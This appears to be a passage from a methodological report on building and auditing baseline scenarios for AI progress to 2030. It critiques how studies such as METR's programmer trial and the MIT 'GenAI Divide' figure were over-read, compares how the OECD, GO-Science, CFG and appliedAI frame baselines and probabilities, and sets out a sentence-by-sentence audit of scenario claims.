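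A trial with too few participants can miss a real effect, so this result shouldn't be read as "AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory". Suppose, as an invented example, that about half of 153 people get AI help, and that 10 per cent of those without it complete the work. If AI doubled the success rate to 20 per cent, a trial of that size would fail to find a significant difference about six times in ten, by the author's calculation. When success is rare, even a large proportional effect is hard to detect. A writer therefore needs the range of effects compatible with the data, which "not significant" doesn't provide.

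The trial also tested only mid-2025 models, so it can't show how much later models would help a novice, and a baseline for 2030 is about later models. The defensible wording is that "a trial with mid-2025 models found no significant benefit for novices on its main measure". Whether AI will help novices in 2030 remains open, and might be better treated as a critical uncertainty than settled in the baseline.

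### The 95 per cent of pilots

Fortune (2025) reported that about 5 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots (trial runs of a tool before wider use) achieved rapid revenue growth, while the vast majority stalled. People often shorten this to "95 per cent of AI pilots fail". The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report produced with Project NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The report labels its findings preliminary.

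The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. One chart shows how far organisations had got with two kinds of AI tool.

| Stage reached | General chatbots (% of organisations) | Task-specific tools (% of organisations) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80 | 60 |
| Piloted | 50 | 20 |
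| Successfully implemented | 40 | 5 |

The 95 per cent includes every organisation that had not succeeded with a task-specific tool, even the 80 per cent that had never piloted one and so could not have had a failed pilot. Of the 20 per cent that had piloted one, a quarter succeeded, so about 75 per cent of the organisations that tried a task-specific tool had not succeeded with it. For general chatbots, the figure was only 20 per cent. These are the present author's calculations from the report's figures, although Challapally and colleagues make a similar one for chatbots and get a success rate of about 83 per cent.

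The report's wording makes the confusion almost inevitable because it uses the 5 per cent figure for three different things: organisations getting any return at all, pilots "extracting millions in value", and custom tools that reach production. It also defines success in two ways. A note under the chart counts a tool as successful if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, while the appendix requires deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets.

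The 5 per cent figure is itself uncertain. If it refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it means two or three of them. For three out of 52, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 per cent, and that assumes a random sample. Challapally and colleagues say that the figures are only "directionally accurate", that companies willing to talk may be unusual, and that six months may be too short to see a project succeed.

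Another reason for caution is that the report's only named reviewer is also one of its authors. The report also recommends frameworks such as NANDA as part of the solution to the problem it describes, so the project had an interest in what the report concluded. Some of the findings don't fit a story of failure, since workers at more than 90 per cent of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, and some firms saved millions of dollars a year on outsourced work.

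Fortune's version added errors. It said the study was based on 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, when the actual numbers were 52 and 153. It also defined success as rapid revenue growth, which would exclude a company that used AI to cut its costs.

A baseline written that autumn could have included the sentence, "In a small set of interviews in early 2025, few organisations reported a marked benefit from custom AI tools, while general chatbots were much more widely used." The finding is useful evidence that companies were slow to turn AI into profit. It doesn't support a scenario in which 95 per cent of company projects keep failing until 2030, because the report covers six months and contains no trend.

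### Why it keeps happening

The errors arose at different stages. The A-Lab team overstated their findings, and Toner-Rodgers's data were unreliable. METR's 2025 result was sound, but others exaggerated or misreported it. The 95 per cent figure rested on weak evidence and was repeated carelessly. Checking only whether a study is good would have caught some of these problems and missed the rest.

Replication, or at least a second look by outsiders, would have helped most with the two materials studies. Leeman and colleagues published their critique of the A-Lab paper a little over three months after it appeared, and MIT disowned the Toner-Rodgers paper after about six months. A team that waited six months before using any striking single result would have avoided relying on the first paper and probably the second. The OECD left about four months between its cut-off and publication, so a result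 that appeared just before the cut-off could have been discredited after the report came out.

Results from trials of AI tools go out of date as the tools change. METR tested models from early 2025 and published its results that July, and within seven months it believed that the effect had changed. Trials take time to recruit for, run and analyse, so the most rigorous evidence will usually be about models that companies have already replaced. Stating the model and the date alongside a result is easy, and would have prevented much of the confusion about both the programming and the biology trials.

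This problem may get worse. METR's second experiment broke down largely because programmers had come to depend on AI, which made the comparison group hard to fill as the answer was becoming more interesting. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, and records of how programmers work. Until one of these succeeds, the 2025 figure may remain the easiest to cite because there is no better one.

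Narrow samples can still be informative. Sixteen programmers were enough to show that AI can slow skilled people down without their noticing. People over-read such results when they drop a qualifier, usually the description of who took part. A finding about "programmers working on large projects they knew well" becomes one about "programmers", or a finding about a few dozen organisations becomes one about "companies".

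Much over-reading happens when people copy claims, and journalists aren't the only ones who do it. The OECD's "AI developers" appeared in an official report, and the misread sign appeared in a research review. The corrected A-Lab paper, in the version on the US archive PubMed Central, still has a summary line crediting the laboratory with 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. Anyone who copies that line instead of the abstract above it will repeat the original claim. Checking the full source catches such mistakes, but it would not have exposed the Toner-Rodgers data.

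Claims that overstate what AI can do also tend to be corrected more visibly than claims that understate it. When a discovery turns out to be false, somebody may publish a critique, a correction or a withdrawal that a careful writer can find. But journals don't retract a true result because the models have improved, so a writer who uses the "nineteen per cent slower" result has to check whether anyone has tested newer tools.

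## Should one scenario in a set be called the baseline?

A "trends continue" scenario is usually presented as one of several, and its writers have to decide whether to single it out. Five sets of AI futures handle this differently. Two come from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science): *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) and its 2026 update. The others come from the OECD, the Brussels think tank CFG (*The future of AI*), and Germany's appliedAI Institute (*Preparing for the Age of AI*).

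| Set | Futures | Where trends continue | Does the publisher call that future likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 set | 5 | In none by name | No |
| GO-Science, 2026 set | 5, on 3 trajectories | On the middle trajectory (2 scenarios) | No |
| OECD | 4, with 8 variants | In the third of four, from slowest to fastest | No |
| CFG | 5, with 10 endings | In none by name | No |
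| appliedAI Institute | 3 | In the middle one | Yes, at 50% |

### How the sets are laid out

For the 2023 set, officials chose five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. They gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. According to GO-Science, the team dropped 19 as implausible or incoherent, and experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. The team deliberately left out mostly benign futures. It also left out any new UK policy, even though it considered it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so it didn't expect any of the five scenarios to come true as written.

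The 2026 set has six uncertainties, each on a scale from 1 to 5, which allows 5^6 = 15,625 combinations, so its five scenarios are a tiny sample. GO-Science groups them by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off relative to current trends. Progress continues on trend in two of them. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most of the work, while in Transformation Economy AI displaces a large share of office workers and most of the profits go abroad. Anyone who wanted a single baseline from this set would have to choose between these two, and couldn't use the trend in capabilities to decide because both scenarios follow it.

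The OECD varies only the pace of progress between its four main scenarios and treats them all alike. Each has a summary, an account of how it might come about, reasons for and against it, and a historical precedent. The precedent for Progress Stalls is the speed of airliners, which levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960, and the precedent for Progress Accelerates is the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell faster than exponentially for two decades. Each main scenario has two variants, in which some abilities get ahead of the others or fall behind.

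| Main scenario | Variant | Difference from the main scenario on the 1–5 indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | AI as a Narrow Tool | Problem solving +1 |
| Progress Stalls | Simple AI Agents | Metacognition +1 |
| Progress Slows | Simple Robots | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence +1 each |
| Progress Slows | Socially-Limited AI | Social interaction −1 |
| Progress Continues | Forgetful AI | Social interaction, problem solving and memory −1 each |
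| Progress Continues | Digital-Only AI | Vision, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence −1 each |
| Progress Accelerates | Artificial General Intelligence | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence +1 each, so human level on all nine |
| Progress Accelerates | Superintelligence | Above human level on seven indicators, human level on the two physical ones |

Progress Continues is the only main scenario whose variants both lower its scores. A planner who adopted it as a baseline and tested plans only against its own variants would be prepared for worse results than expected but not for better ones.

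CFG started from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, which have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded many by judgement, looking at two or three answers at a time, and grouped the rest into storylines that became five scenarios with two endings each. Some discarded combinations were quite plausible. The team said it left out a world with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because that world is unlikely. The share of scenarios in a set that end badly is therefore not the probability of a bad outcome.

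CFG also rejects the idea of a default, arguing that "there is no business-as-usual scenario" because even wide use of today's AI would change work and culture. But that is a claim about society. A baseline in the sense of continued trends would describe AI's capabilities improving at their present rate, which could happen even while society changes a great deal.

The appliedAI Institute looks only 36 months ahead and says its three futures are projections of capability, not full scenarios. It gives Plateau a 5 per cent chance, Continued Pace 50 per cent and Accelerated 45 per cent, and calls Continued Pace the "trend continues" baseline.

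### The default that nobody names

A set of scenarios can have a baseline even if none is labelled as one. "Slows" and "accelerates" only make sense relative to some pace, so the OECD's names and GO-Science's trajectories already treat the present trend as the reference point. The OECD also uses local baselines, colouring each variant's scores green where they are above the main scenario's and red where they are below. This lets readers see that Forgetful AI scores three points lower in total than the main scenario, and which scores fall.

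Organisations have unstated defaults as well. *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "ghost scenario" for the future that a company's present plans take for granted. One of its cases is Unum, a British provider of employee benefits such as income protection insurance. Unum's strategy team reviewed a survey of the company's executives and found that most were extending current trends, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI. The team wrote that future down as one of four scenarios for 2040. It used the other three to challenge that future on two questions: whether AI mainly replaces jobs or creates skilled ones, and how far the government intervenes. Because Unum sells insurance through employers, it would badly want to know if it had been assuming an answer to the first question.

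Ramírez and colleagues developed the method and describe only two companies that used it, so this is evidence that managers found it helpful, but not that they made better decisions. The Unum case still shows that a team can name a default without endorsing it. Unum's ghost scenario was in the set because the executives already believed it, and the team's job was to question it.

Naming a reference scenario also makes it easier to see when a whole set of scenarios leans in one direction. In its appendix on method, CFG assumes that the largest training runs grow between 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, with growth slowing over time in all five scenarios. But CFG's own background research found recent growth of four- to fivefold a year. Over five years, 3.5-fold growth multiplies the size of a run by about 525, while fourfold growth multiplies it by 1,024. Even before the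 slowdown is counted, the largest runs in CFG's fastest scenario would therefore use about half the computing power implied by the low end of the measured trend.

All five of CFG's scenarios fall below the measured trend. CFG has reasons for this, including shortages of power and chips, and it may well be right. Its graphs make the five scenarios easy to compare, but they have no line for the measured trend, so a reader will probably mistake the middle scenario for a continuation of it.

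### "Business as usual" in climate research

Climate researchers have argued over this kind of label for years. Researchers developed RCP8.5, a pathway of very high greenhouse gas emissions, for the 2014 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The modelling behind it assumed that coal burning would rise by 500 per cent by 2100, according to Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre, notes that scientists and journalists widely described RCP8.5 as business as usual, although its developers built it as a high-emissions scenario. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, pointed out that "business as usual" suggests a likely outcome if societies make no concerted effort to cut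 emissions.

In *Emissions*, a January 2020 comment in Nature, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one and argued that more realistic baselines lead to better policy. E&E News' *Worst climate scenario probably won't happen, scientists say* reported one worry, that an unreasonable default makes targets such as the Paris Agreement's look less achievable than they are.

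Hausfather argued that business as usual would probably lead to about 3°C of warming, where earlier projections had typically given 3 to 5°C. A newspaper column then relied on his piece to dismiss the need for rapid cuts in emissions. Mann (2020), replying a month after Hausfather in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, was concerned about how people would use a lower baseline. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in his reply *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but didn't think this would change much of substance.

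Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy argued in a 2020 paper that RCP8.5 tracked the world's cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Critics answered that two newer and lower pathways matched near-term emissions much better, even by the same method. *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy, 2020) defended RCP8.5 as "neither problematic nor misleading". A good match with the recent past can't settle which pathway is the best baseline for 2100, because pathways that start close together can end far apart. AI forecasters have the same difficulty when they project the length of tasks AI can complete, since several curves fit the past about equally well and then diverge.

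RCP8.5's developers hadn't offered it as the default. Other people gave it that label, even though it was the most extreme pathway available. People often cite RCP8.5 as an argument against naming a baseline, and it does show that readers can mistake a scenario for the expected future. But a team that publishes five AI scenarios without saying which one continues present trends risks having someone else choose in the same way, perhaps a journalist who likes the most dramatic one.

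The label "business as usual" also went out of date. Inside Climate News quotes Hausfather and Peters saying that business as usual is no longer what it was a decade ago. The measured pace of AI progress has changed within two years, so including a date in a baseline's name is almost as important as describing the baseline.

Energy agencies instead name a scenario after its condition. The International Energy Agency has a Current Policies Scenario, which counts only policies already in force, and a Stated Policies Scenario, which also counts policies that governments have proposed but not yet adopted. The agency dropped the first from its annual outlook for several years and restored it in 2025, so even experienced specialists don't agree on which condition should be central. But anyone who quotes a number from "Current Policies" has to quote its condition too, which wasn't necessary with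 the 1935 population figure or "business as usual".

### What a label does to the rest of the set

Writers can mistake a baseline for a forecast as easily as readers can. The appliedAI Institute introduces Continued Pace as an extension of current trends. By the end of the same chapter, it says it expects continued progress "as the baseline", although Continued Pace has only an even chance of happening by the institute's own numbers.

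A scenario's position in a set may influence readers as much as the baseline label does. Consumer researchers have found that shoppers tend to choose the middle of three products, and foresight practitioners worry that readers do the same with scenarios. GO-Science and appliedAI both put continued trends in the middle of three. Which scenario is in the middle depends on which extremes are included, so readers who trust the middle one are relying on that choice. The OECD has four scenarios and therefore no single middle, but removing Progress Stalls would put Progress Continues in the middle, while removing Progress Accelerates would put Progress Slows there.

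It's hard to tell how much people believe a middle scenario just because it's in the middle, since it may also be the most likely. When the OECD asked its experts what they expected by 2030, they described levels of performance that matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, the middle two of its four scenarios. The experts were answering open questions, such as what peak performance AI systems would reliably achieve, rather than picking from a list, so a preference for the middle option probably doesn't explain their answers. Their answers also give the OECD's report a rough ranking of its scenarios, although the OECD assigns them no probabilities.

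It is easier to see how the other scenarios can be neglected. The appliedAI Institute recommends 19 measures that suit all three of its futures and 12 more that prepare for Continued Pace or Accelerated. It has no separate group for Plateau, whose effects it treats as the minimum to expect in any future. A government that prepared only for continued progress would have no plan for the separate problems a slowdown can bring. In Slow Burn, one of GO-Science's two slower scenarios, AI shares fall in 2028, credit and business investment contract, and many start-ups collapse.

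Dator's rule of equal odds guards against this neglect in a workshop, but it works less well for a finance ministry, which has one budget and can't commit all of it to each of the four scenarios.

### "Plausible", or 50 per cent?

Four of the five sets give no probabilities. The OECD finds the evidence too uncertain, and its experts had little confidence in their own predictions. GO-Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its report and argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, doesn't go away when someone calculates probabilities. CFG considered assigning probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead there. Ramírez and colleagues go furthest, holding that nobody can judge what is probable under deep uncertainty. In their method, a useful scenario is plausible rather than probable.

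Assigning probabilities to scenarios is also technically difficult, because probabilities that add up to 100 per cent need outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility. GO-Science says that its scenarios aren't mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each. The OECD notes that progress could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop, which would match one of its scenarios at first and another later.

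Adding detail to a baseline makes it less probable. Suppose a scenario specifies six outcomes, and each has a 60 per cent chance given the ones before it. The chance that all six occur is 0.6^6, or a little under 5 per cent. A long, detailed baseline is therefore improbable however sensible its parts are, and a probability given for the whole scenario would either look absurdly small or apply to something vaguer than the scenario describes.

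Forecasters reply, with good reason, that nobody can check "plausible" without a number, least of all in a set that runs from a stall to superintelligence. Decisions also need probabilities. In an invented example, a training scheme costs €1 million and saves €5 million if AI progress accelerates, but nothing otherwise. At a 45 per cent chance of acceleration, the expected saving is €2.25 million and the scheme is worth paying for, but at 10 per cent the expected saving is €0.5 million and it isn't. An official who approves or rejects the scheme is acting on some probability, even if it is unstated.

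The appliedAI figures show what a number makes possible. A common test is the Brier score, which takes the gap between each probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others), squares the gaps and adds them up. Lower is better. If Continued Pace comes about, the institute will score

(0.05 − 0)² + (0.50 − 1)² + (0.45 − 0)² = 0.455

The institute would score 0.555 if Accelerated happened and 1.355 if Plateau did. Someone who knew nothing and gave each future a one-in-three chance would score 0.667 whatever happened. By the author's calculation, the institute would do better than that in two of the three cases and much worse under Plateau. One result wouldn't prove much about its judgement, but a record of many such forecasts would.

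Precise figures like these can also mislead. The appliedAI Institute reached them through what it calls structured judgement, assessing four drivers of progress (new ways of building and training models, the reliability of agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics) and weighting them roughly equally. It gives Plateau only 5 per cent because all four would have to stagnate at once, and because it knows of no major expert who predicts stagnation. But capabilities improve only marginally in Plateau and at roughly the pace of recent years in Continued Pace, so progress at half that pace fits neither scenario. The OECD has a scenario for such progress, and it is one of the two that the OECD's experts expected. Part of the 95 per cent that appliedAI gives to its two faster futures may therefore come from leaving out this slower one.

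A fairly simple remedy for this problem is to leave the stories without numbers and put probabilities on measurable outcomes that cover every possibility without overlapping. None of the five teams does this for its set as a whole. For AI adoption, the outcomes could be that the share of American firms using AI in June 2030 is below 40 per cent, from 40 to 60 per cent, or above 60 per cent. A statistical agency will probably publish the figure. Task lengths would be a worse choice at present, because METR can't reliably measure them beyond 16 hours, and a forecast of something that can't be measured is as hard to check as the word "plausible".

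The baseline scenario can have a name that states its condition and date, such as "Trends of October 2026 continue". The writer can print the chance that each measured outcome will match the scenario next to the name. If the scenario has half of American firms using AI in 2030 and the writer gives the band around that figure a 45 per cent chance, readers will see that the baseline is a reference point and is more likely than not to be wrong.

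## How is a draft checked for claims that go beyond the evidence?

A baseline with a clear name and a stated probability can still contain sentences that claim more than anyone has shown. The most direct way to find them is to go through the draft sentence by sentence and ask what supports each one. Neither the OECD nor GO-Science describes such a check. Both had experts review their drafts, but the OECD says its review tested the list of key uncertainties against a wider range of views, which is different from checking the wording. The audit below is this report's own procedure, although intelligence analysts and climate scientists have used several of its steps for years.

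### Four kinds of statement

The auditor begins by sorting every statement in the draft into one of four categories. An observation reports what someone has measured or seen. An extrapolation extends observations by calculation, under a stated condition. An assumption is a claim the writer accepts without conclusive evidence because the rest of the scenario needs it. An invention is a detail that makes the story concrete but that nothing else depends on.

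The auditor can tell an assumption from an invention by changing the statement and seeing whether anything else in the scenario has to change. In GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario, a market correction in 2028 shrinks business investment, and by 2030 the leading AI developers are concentrating more on turning existing models into products. The story would be much the same if the correction came in 2027, so the year is an invention. Without any correction, the developers would have less reason to focus on products, so the correction is an assumption.

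Many sentences mix different kinds of claim, such as observations and assumptions, and need to be split. In Progress Continues, the OECD describes systems that can "learn on the job" to some extent by using very large context windows (the amount of material a model can consider at once), databases of key facts and regular retraining. It is an observation that these techniques already exist, but the OECD also assumes that they will be good enough by 2030 to stand in for real learning. It drops that assumption in the Forgetful AI variant.

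### Checking the observations

For each observation, the auditor looks up the source, the date, the population, the model tested and the stage of evidence. This includes checking who had a say in the source's text. For example, METR disclosed in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. An auditor shouldn't count that evaluation and an OpenAI announcement as two independent sources, although the approval requirement doesn't make the result wrong.

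Most errors about dates come from small words such as "now". The OECD reports that AI systems are "now" making steady progress on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, citing a rise from 2 per cent of problems solved in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2025. That "now" means 2025, so a writer who copies the sentence in late 2026 will be presenting old results as current.

The population a claim covers can also be a set of languages. According to the OECD, AI systems have matched human translators on one benchmark, but only for widely spoken languages, and they perform substantially worse on reasoning tasks in languages with little training data. The claim "AI translates as well as people" goes beyond this evidence because the benchmark result doesn't cover most of the world's languages.

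Claims about what AI can't do often rely on tests of old models. The OECD says AI systems seem to lag furthest behind people on open-ended creative work, and cites as an example a finding that readers rated stories by GPT-4 and GPT-4o as less novel than human ones. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, more than two years before the OECD's cut-off. Because the OECD names the models, readers can check how old they are, but they can't do so if a scenario writer shortens the finding to "AI writes unoriginal stories."

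The last check is whether the claim is broader than its stage of evidence supports, on the scale from a single demonstration to aggregate data. GO-Science writes that AI systems crossed critical thresholds in 2025 and were "found" to increase the risk of severe misuse substantially, citing an Anthropic press release. An auditor would check whether somebody measured that increase or the company tightened its safeguards as a precaution.

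### Tense and strength

A draft should report a single study's result in the past tense and use an "if" when it extrapolates. Tense is a less reliable guide in scenarios, because their writers describe 2030 in the present tense. For example, the OECD's scenario Progress Stalls says that AI systems "continue to struggle" with novel problems. This implies that they already struggled in 2025, and the auditor has to check that claim as an observation.

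Claims that use the word "will" need especially close checking. GO-Science says its scenarios are not predictions, but its first key finding is that "AI capabilities will continue to increase". Capabilities do increase in all five scenarios, but they had to, because even the lowest score on the capability scale stands for systems substantially more capable than today's. The finding may well be right, but the scenarios can't be evidence for it. An accurate wording would be "All five scenarios assume that AI capabilities keep increasing".

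AI writers could borrow the scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses to rate confidence in a claim. Under guidance issued in 2010, IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They separately rate agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high, and lowest when the evidence is limited and agreement is low. There is no formula for the cases in between, so authors have to use judgement.

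The IPCC keeps probability on a separate scale, where "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent. Authors should use this scale only where they can quantify the uncertainty. Without that rule, writers can easily use "likely" to mean that they feel fairly comfortable with a claim.

Here is how the author would rate some claims from earlier in this subject.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
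|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who adopt AI tools submit more code | Robust | High | High |
| Training runs can keep growing at their present pace until 2030 | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| AI speeds up experienced programmers on large projects they know well | Limited | Low | Very low |

An auditor who only counted studies would rate the claim about training runs higher, but most of those studies come from one organisation, Epoch AI. Agreement between sources adds confidence only if they could have disagreed. The OECD and GO-Science both cite METR's task lengths, so their citations count as one set of measurements.

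### Testing the assumptions

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, an unclassified manual for intelligence analysts, describes a procedure called the key assumptions check for examining claims that no observation supports. Analysts write down their current conclusion where everyone can see it, then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to hold. They ask why each premise must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions. Finally, they cut the list to the premises that the conclusion can't hold without, and note what information would undermine them.

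One of the CIA's examples is the hunt for the Washington-area sniper in 2002. Investigators pictured a lone white man with military training, driving a white van, but the killers turned out to be two black men in a blue car. The investigators' picture combined several assumptions, and each needed its own evidence.

*Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary of the method of that name, says the check is most useful at the start of a project. It also recommends it before finalising any judgement and whenever a group has worked on an issue long enough to have a fixed view. Another summary with the same title, which draws on a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson, advises bringing in outsiders and sorting the assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported. Outsiders are useful because a team that has spent a year on AI scenarios may no longer notice its own assumptions.

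Suppose a draft concludes that AI systems will complete month-long software projects in 2030. One stated premise is that the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months. The evidence supports this up to 2026, though recent growth has been faster. Unstated premises include that real projects resemble METR's self-contained tasks, and that AI companies' revenues keep growing fast enough to pay for larger training runs. Both are uncertain. Another unstated premise, such as that no government limits the size of training runs, might have no support at all.

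A related test is to remove one result at a time, along with everything the writer calculated from it, and read what is left. If the OECD removed the trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down, it would lose one of five reasons for doubting Progress Accelerates, but the scenario would change little. Removing METR's task lengths would eliminate all seven projections in the four scenarios, because the OECD took every starting length and doubling time from METR. The capability scores would remain, since they came from experts' judgement, but no measurement would support the claim about month-long tasks.

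The scenario can keep the claim, but its writers should tell readers about that dependence and look for a second measure. The test can also miss a dependence when two results come from the same data, because the scenario still seems to stand if an auditor removes only one of them. Auditors should therefore remove results that share a team or a dataset at the same time.

### What AI teams publish

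The OECD's report comes closest to an audit when it lists reasons for and against the plausibility of each scenario. Progress Stalls has five reasons for and two against, Progress Slows six and three, and Progress Continues four and two. Only Progress Accelerates has more reasons against (five) than for (three). These counts mean little on their own because the OECD doesn't weight the reasons.

The lists let readers of a scenario see the case against it. For example, readers of Progress Slows learn that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models took about a hundred times as much computing power as the one before, which makes further growth expensive. They also learn that the five highest-spending American companies were projected to invest $736 billion over 2025 and 2026, which suggests that these companies expect further growth to be profitable.

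Sorting the reasons for each scenario by kind shows where a possibility has been labelled as evidence. All five reasons for Progress Stalls concern what "may" happen, such as that new algorithms may not emerge. The OECD accurately labels its lists of reasons "Reasoning" for three of the scenarios. For Progress Accelerates, it changes the label to "Evidence", but one item is that AI systems "could potentially" discover better algorithms by themselves, which is a possibility. This mislabelling matters most here because Progress Accelerates is the boldest main scenario.

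The lists of reasons also apply to whole scenarios. If a reason against Progress Continues proved correct, a reader would have grounds to doubt the scenario but would not know which of its sentences to remove.

GO-Science instead publishes a list of limitations before the scenarios. Some entries state an assumption and what would follow if it were false. For example, if adoption didn't keep up with capability, AI might displace fewer workers than the scenarios describe. GO-Science also warns that shortages of energy, data and computing power could restrict widespread use of AI in many futures, not only in those that mention them. Public trust could be one of the strongest influences on adoption, particularly if it led to government intervention, which the scenarios exclude. Other entries list effects that readers may want to add, such as those on job quality, loneliness or education.

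A caveat works better beside the figure than in a list, because somebody who copies the passage will probably copy the warning too. GO-Science reports that the length of software task AI could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It adds almost immediately that the measure covers particular tasks at partial reliability and doesn't imply the same independence in real work.

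### An invented paragraph, corrected

The following paragraph is an illustration written for this purpose. Nobody has published it, but it misuses three real results.

> AI systems can now work alone for almost three hours. They write nearly a third of the world's software, and the drugs they discover succeed more often than those that people find. By 2030, they will finish projects that take several weeks. Large firms will have reorganised around them, and an insurer in Leeds will handle its claims with a staff of four.

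| Draft | Kind | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone for almost three hours | Observation | In late 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. |
| Write nearly a third of the world's software | Observation | In December 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29 per cent of the Python code produced by US programmers. |
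| Drugs succeed more often | Observation | In 2023, 67 molecules discovered with AI were in clinical trials, and their success rates were similar to or higher than the industry's past average. |
| Will finish projects that take several weeks | Extrapolation | If the task length keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach about 630 hours of skilled work by mid-2030, still at a 50 per cent success rate. |
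| Firms will have reorganised | Assumption | This scenario assumes that large firms reorganise their work around AI by 2030. |
| The insurer in Leeds | Invention | In one imagined firm, an insurer in Leeds, four people handle all the claims. |

The first sentence presents the time a task takes a person as the time an AI system can run, and it leaves out the failures. METR's summary is a good example to follow because it gives the success rate, the range and the best estimate together. The date of the estimate also matters, because METR has elsewhere estimated 173 minutes for the same AI model.

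The other two observations come from the OECD. The draft takes a share measured for one programming language in one country and applies it to all the world's software. That share had been rising quickly since 2021, so it is probably higher by now, but the writer needs a newer source to say so. In the sentence about drugs, the draft changes "similar or higher" to "more often". The correction is still incomplete because it doesn't say which phase of trials the comparison covers. The phase matters because most drugs that pass an early safety trial never reach patients. An auditor would have to find it in the original study.

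An audit can strengthen a claim as well as weaken it. Here, the extrapolation gives longer tasks than the draft's "several weeks". By the author's calculation, 162 minutes doubles nearly eight times in the 55 months to the end of June 2030, which gives between fifteen and sixteen working weeks at 50 per cent success. For GPT-5, the OECD gives a task length of 26 minutes at 80 per cent success, against 137 or 217 minutes at 50 per cent (its annex has both figures). If the ratio stayed in that range, the length at 80 per cent success in mid-2030 would be about two to three weeks. "Several weeks" is therefore roughly right at 80 per cent success but far too low at 50 per cent, so the writer has to choose a success rate and state it.

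Another check is to remove the results one at a time. Removing the Python and drug figures would not change the paragraph's account of 2030, so they don't support it, even though they make it sound well supported. The writer should cut them or use them, for example by basing a projection for drug development on the trials.

### Auditing the OECD's projections

The OECD's report is much more careful than the invented paragraph, but its projected task lengths have some problems too. The figures below come from a copy of the February 2026 PDF hosted by Astrid, an Italian research foundation. The OECD may have corrected its own copy since, so anyone reporting an error should check there first.

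In Progress Continues, the 24 days projected for software tasks are 24-hour days, so they equal about 585 hours of skilled work, or 73 eight-hour working days. The annex confirms this, because its one-month limit of 43,830 minutes counts every hour in a month, not just working hours.

The scenario's text describes the same systems as completing tasks that would take a person "roughly a month". The projection is 585 hours, which is three and a half months at METR's 167 working hours a month. But the OECD states above the projections that they are for 50 per cent success, and its GPT-5 figures suggest that this projection would be less than a month at 80 per cent. A reader who corrects the unit but overlooks the success rate could therefore end up further from the truth. The text could make both clear by saying "about 585 hours of skilled work, at a 50 per cent success rate".

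A second problem is in the row for scientific reasoning, where the projection is "1 month" if progress continues but ">1 month" if it slows. This seems to imply that slower progress leads to greater capability. Scientific task lengths begin at 741 minutes and double every 2.5 months, so if progress continues they pass the one-month limit after about 15 months. Even if each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last, they reach around 160,000 minutes by mid-2030, nearly four times the limit. Both entries should therefore be ">1 month", and somebody probably left the ">" out of the first.

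The author recalculated the other rows from the OECD's starting lengths and doubling times. Fifty-six months of growth reproduces the OECD's 24 days for software, but it gives about 4 days for navigating websites, where the OECD has 14, and about 19 hours for the simulated robot arm, where the OECD has 2 days. Sixty-five months reproduces the OECD's figures for both websites and the robot arm. The OECD may have started these two rows in early 2025, perhaps because the newest results were from then. That could be a reasonable choice, but the annex gives no starting dates.

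The smaller discrepancies are mostly harmless. In Progress Stalls, the task length for mathematics doubles from 119 minutes to 238, two minutes short of four hours. The OECD reports this as "3 hours", seemingly because it drops fractions instead of rounding. The annex also gives six months as the doubling time on current trends, although its table lists doubling times from 2.5 to 20 months.

None of this changes which scenarios are plausible, and the OECD calls the projections illustrative. The unit is the first thing to fix, because people will quote "24 days" without the annex.

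### Room for bold claims

A critic could say that audits make scenarios longer and duller, as happened with the corrected paragraph about AI in 2030. GO-Science deliberately made its scenarios "stretching" to push policymakers to challenge their assumptions. If an auditor limits every sentence to what has already been shown, a scenario for 2030 will only describe 2026. The most important change may be one that had no good evidence at the cut-off.

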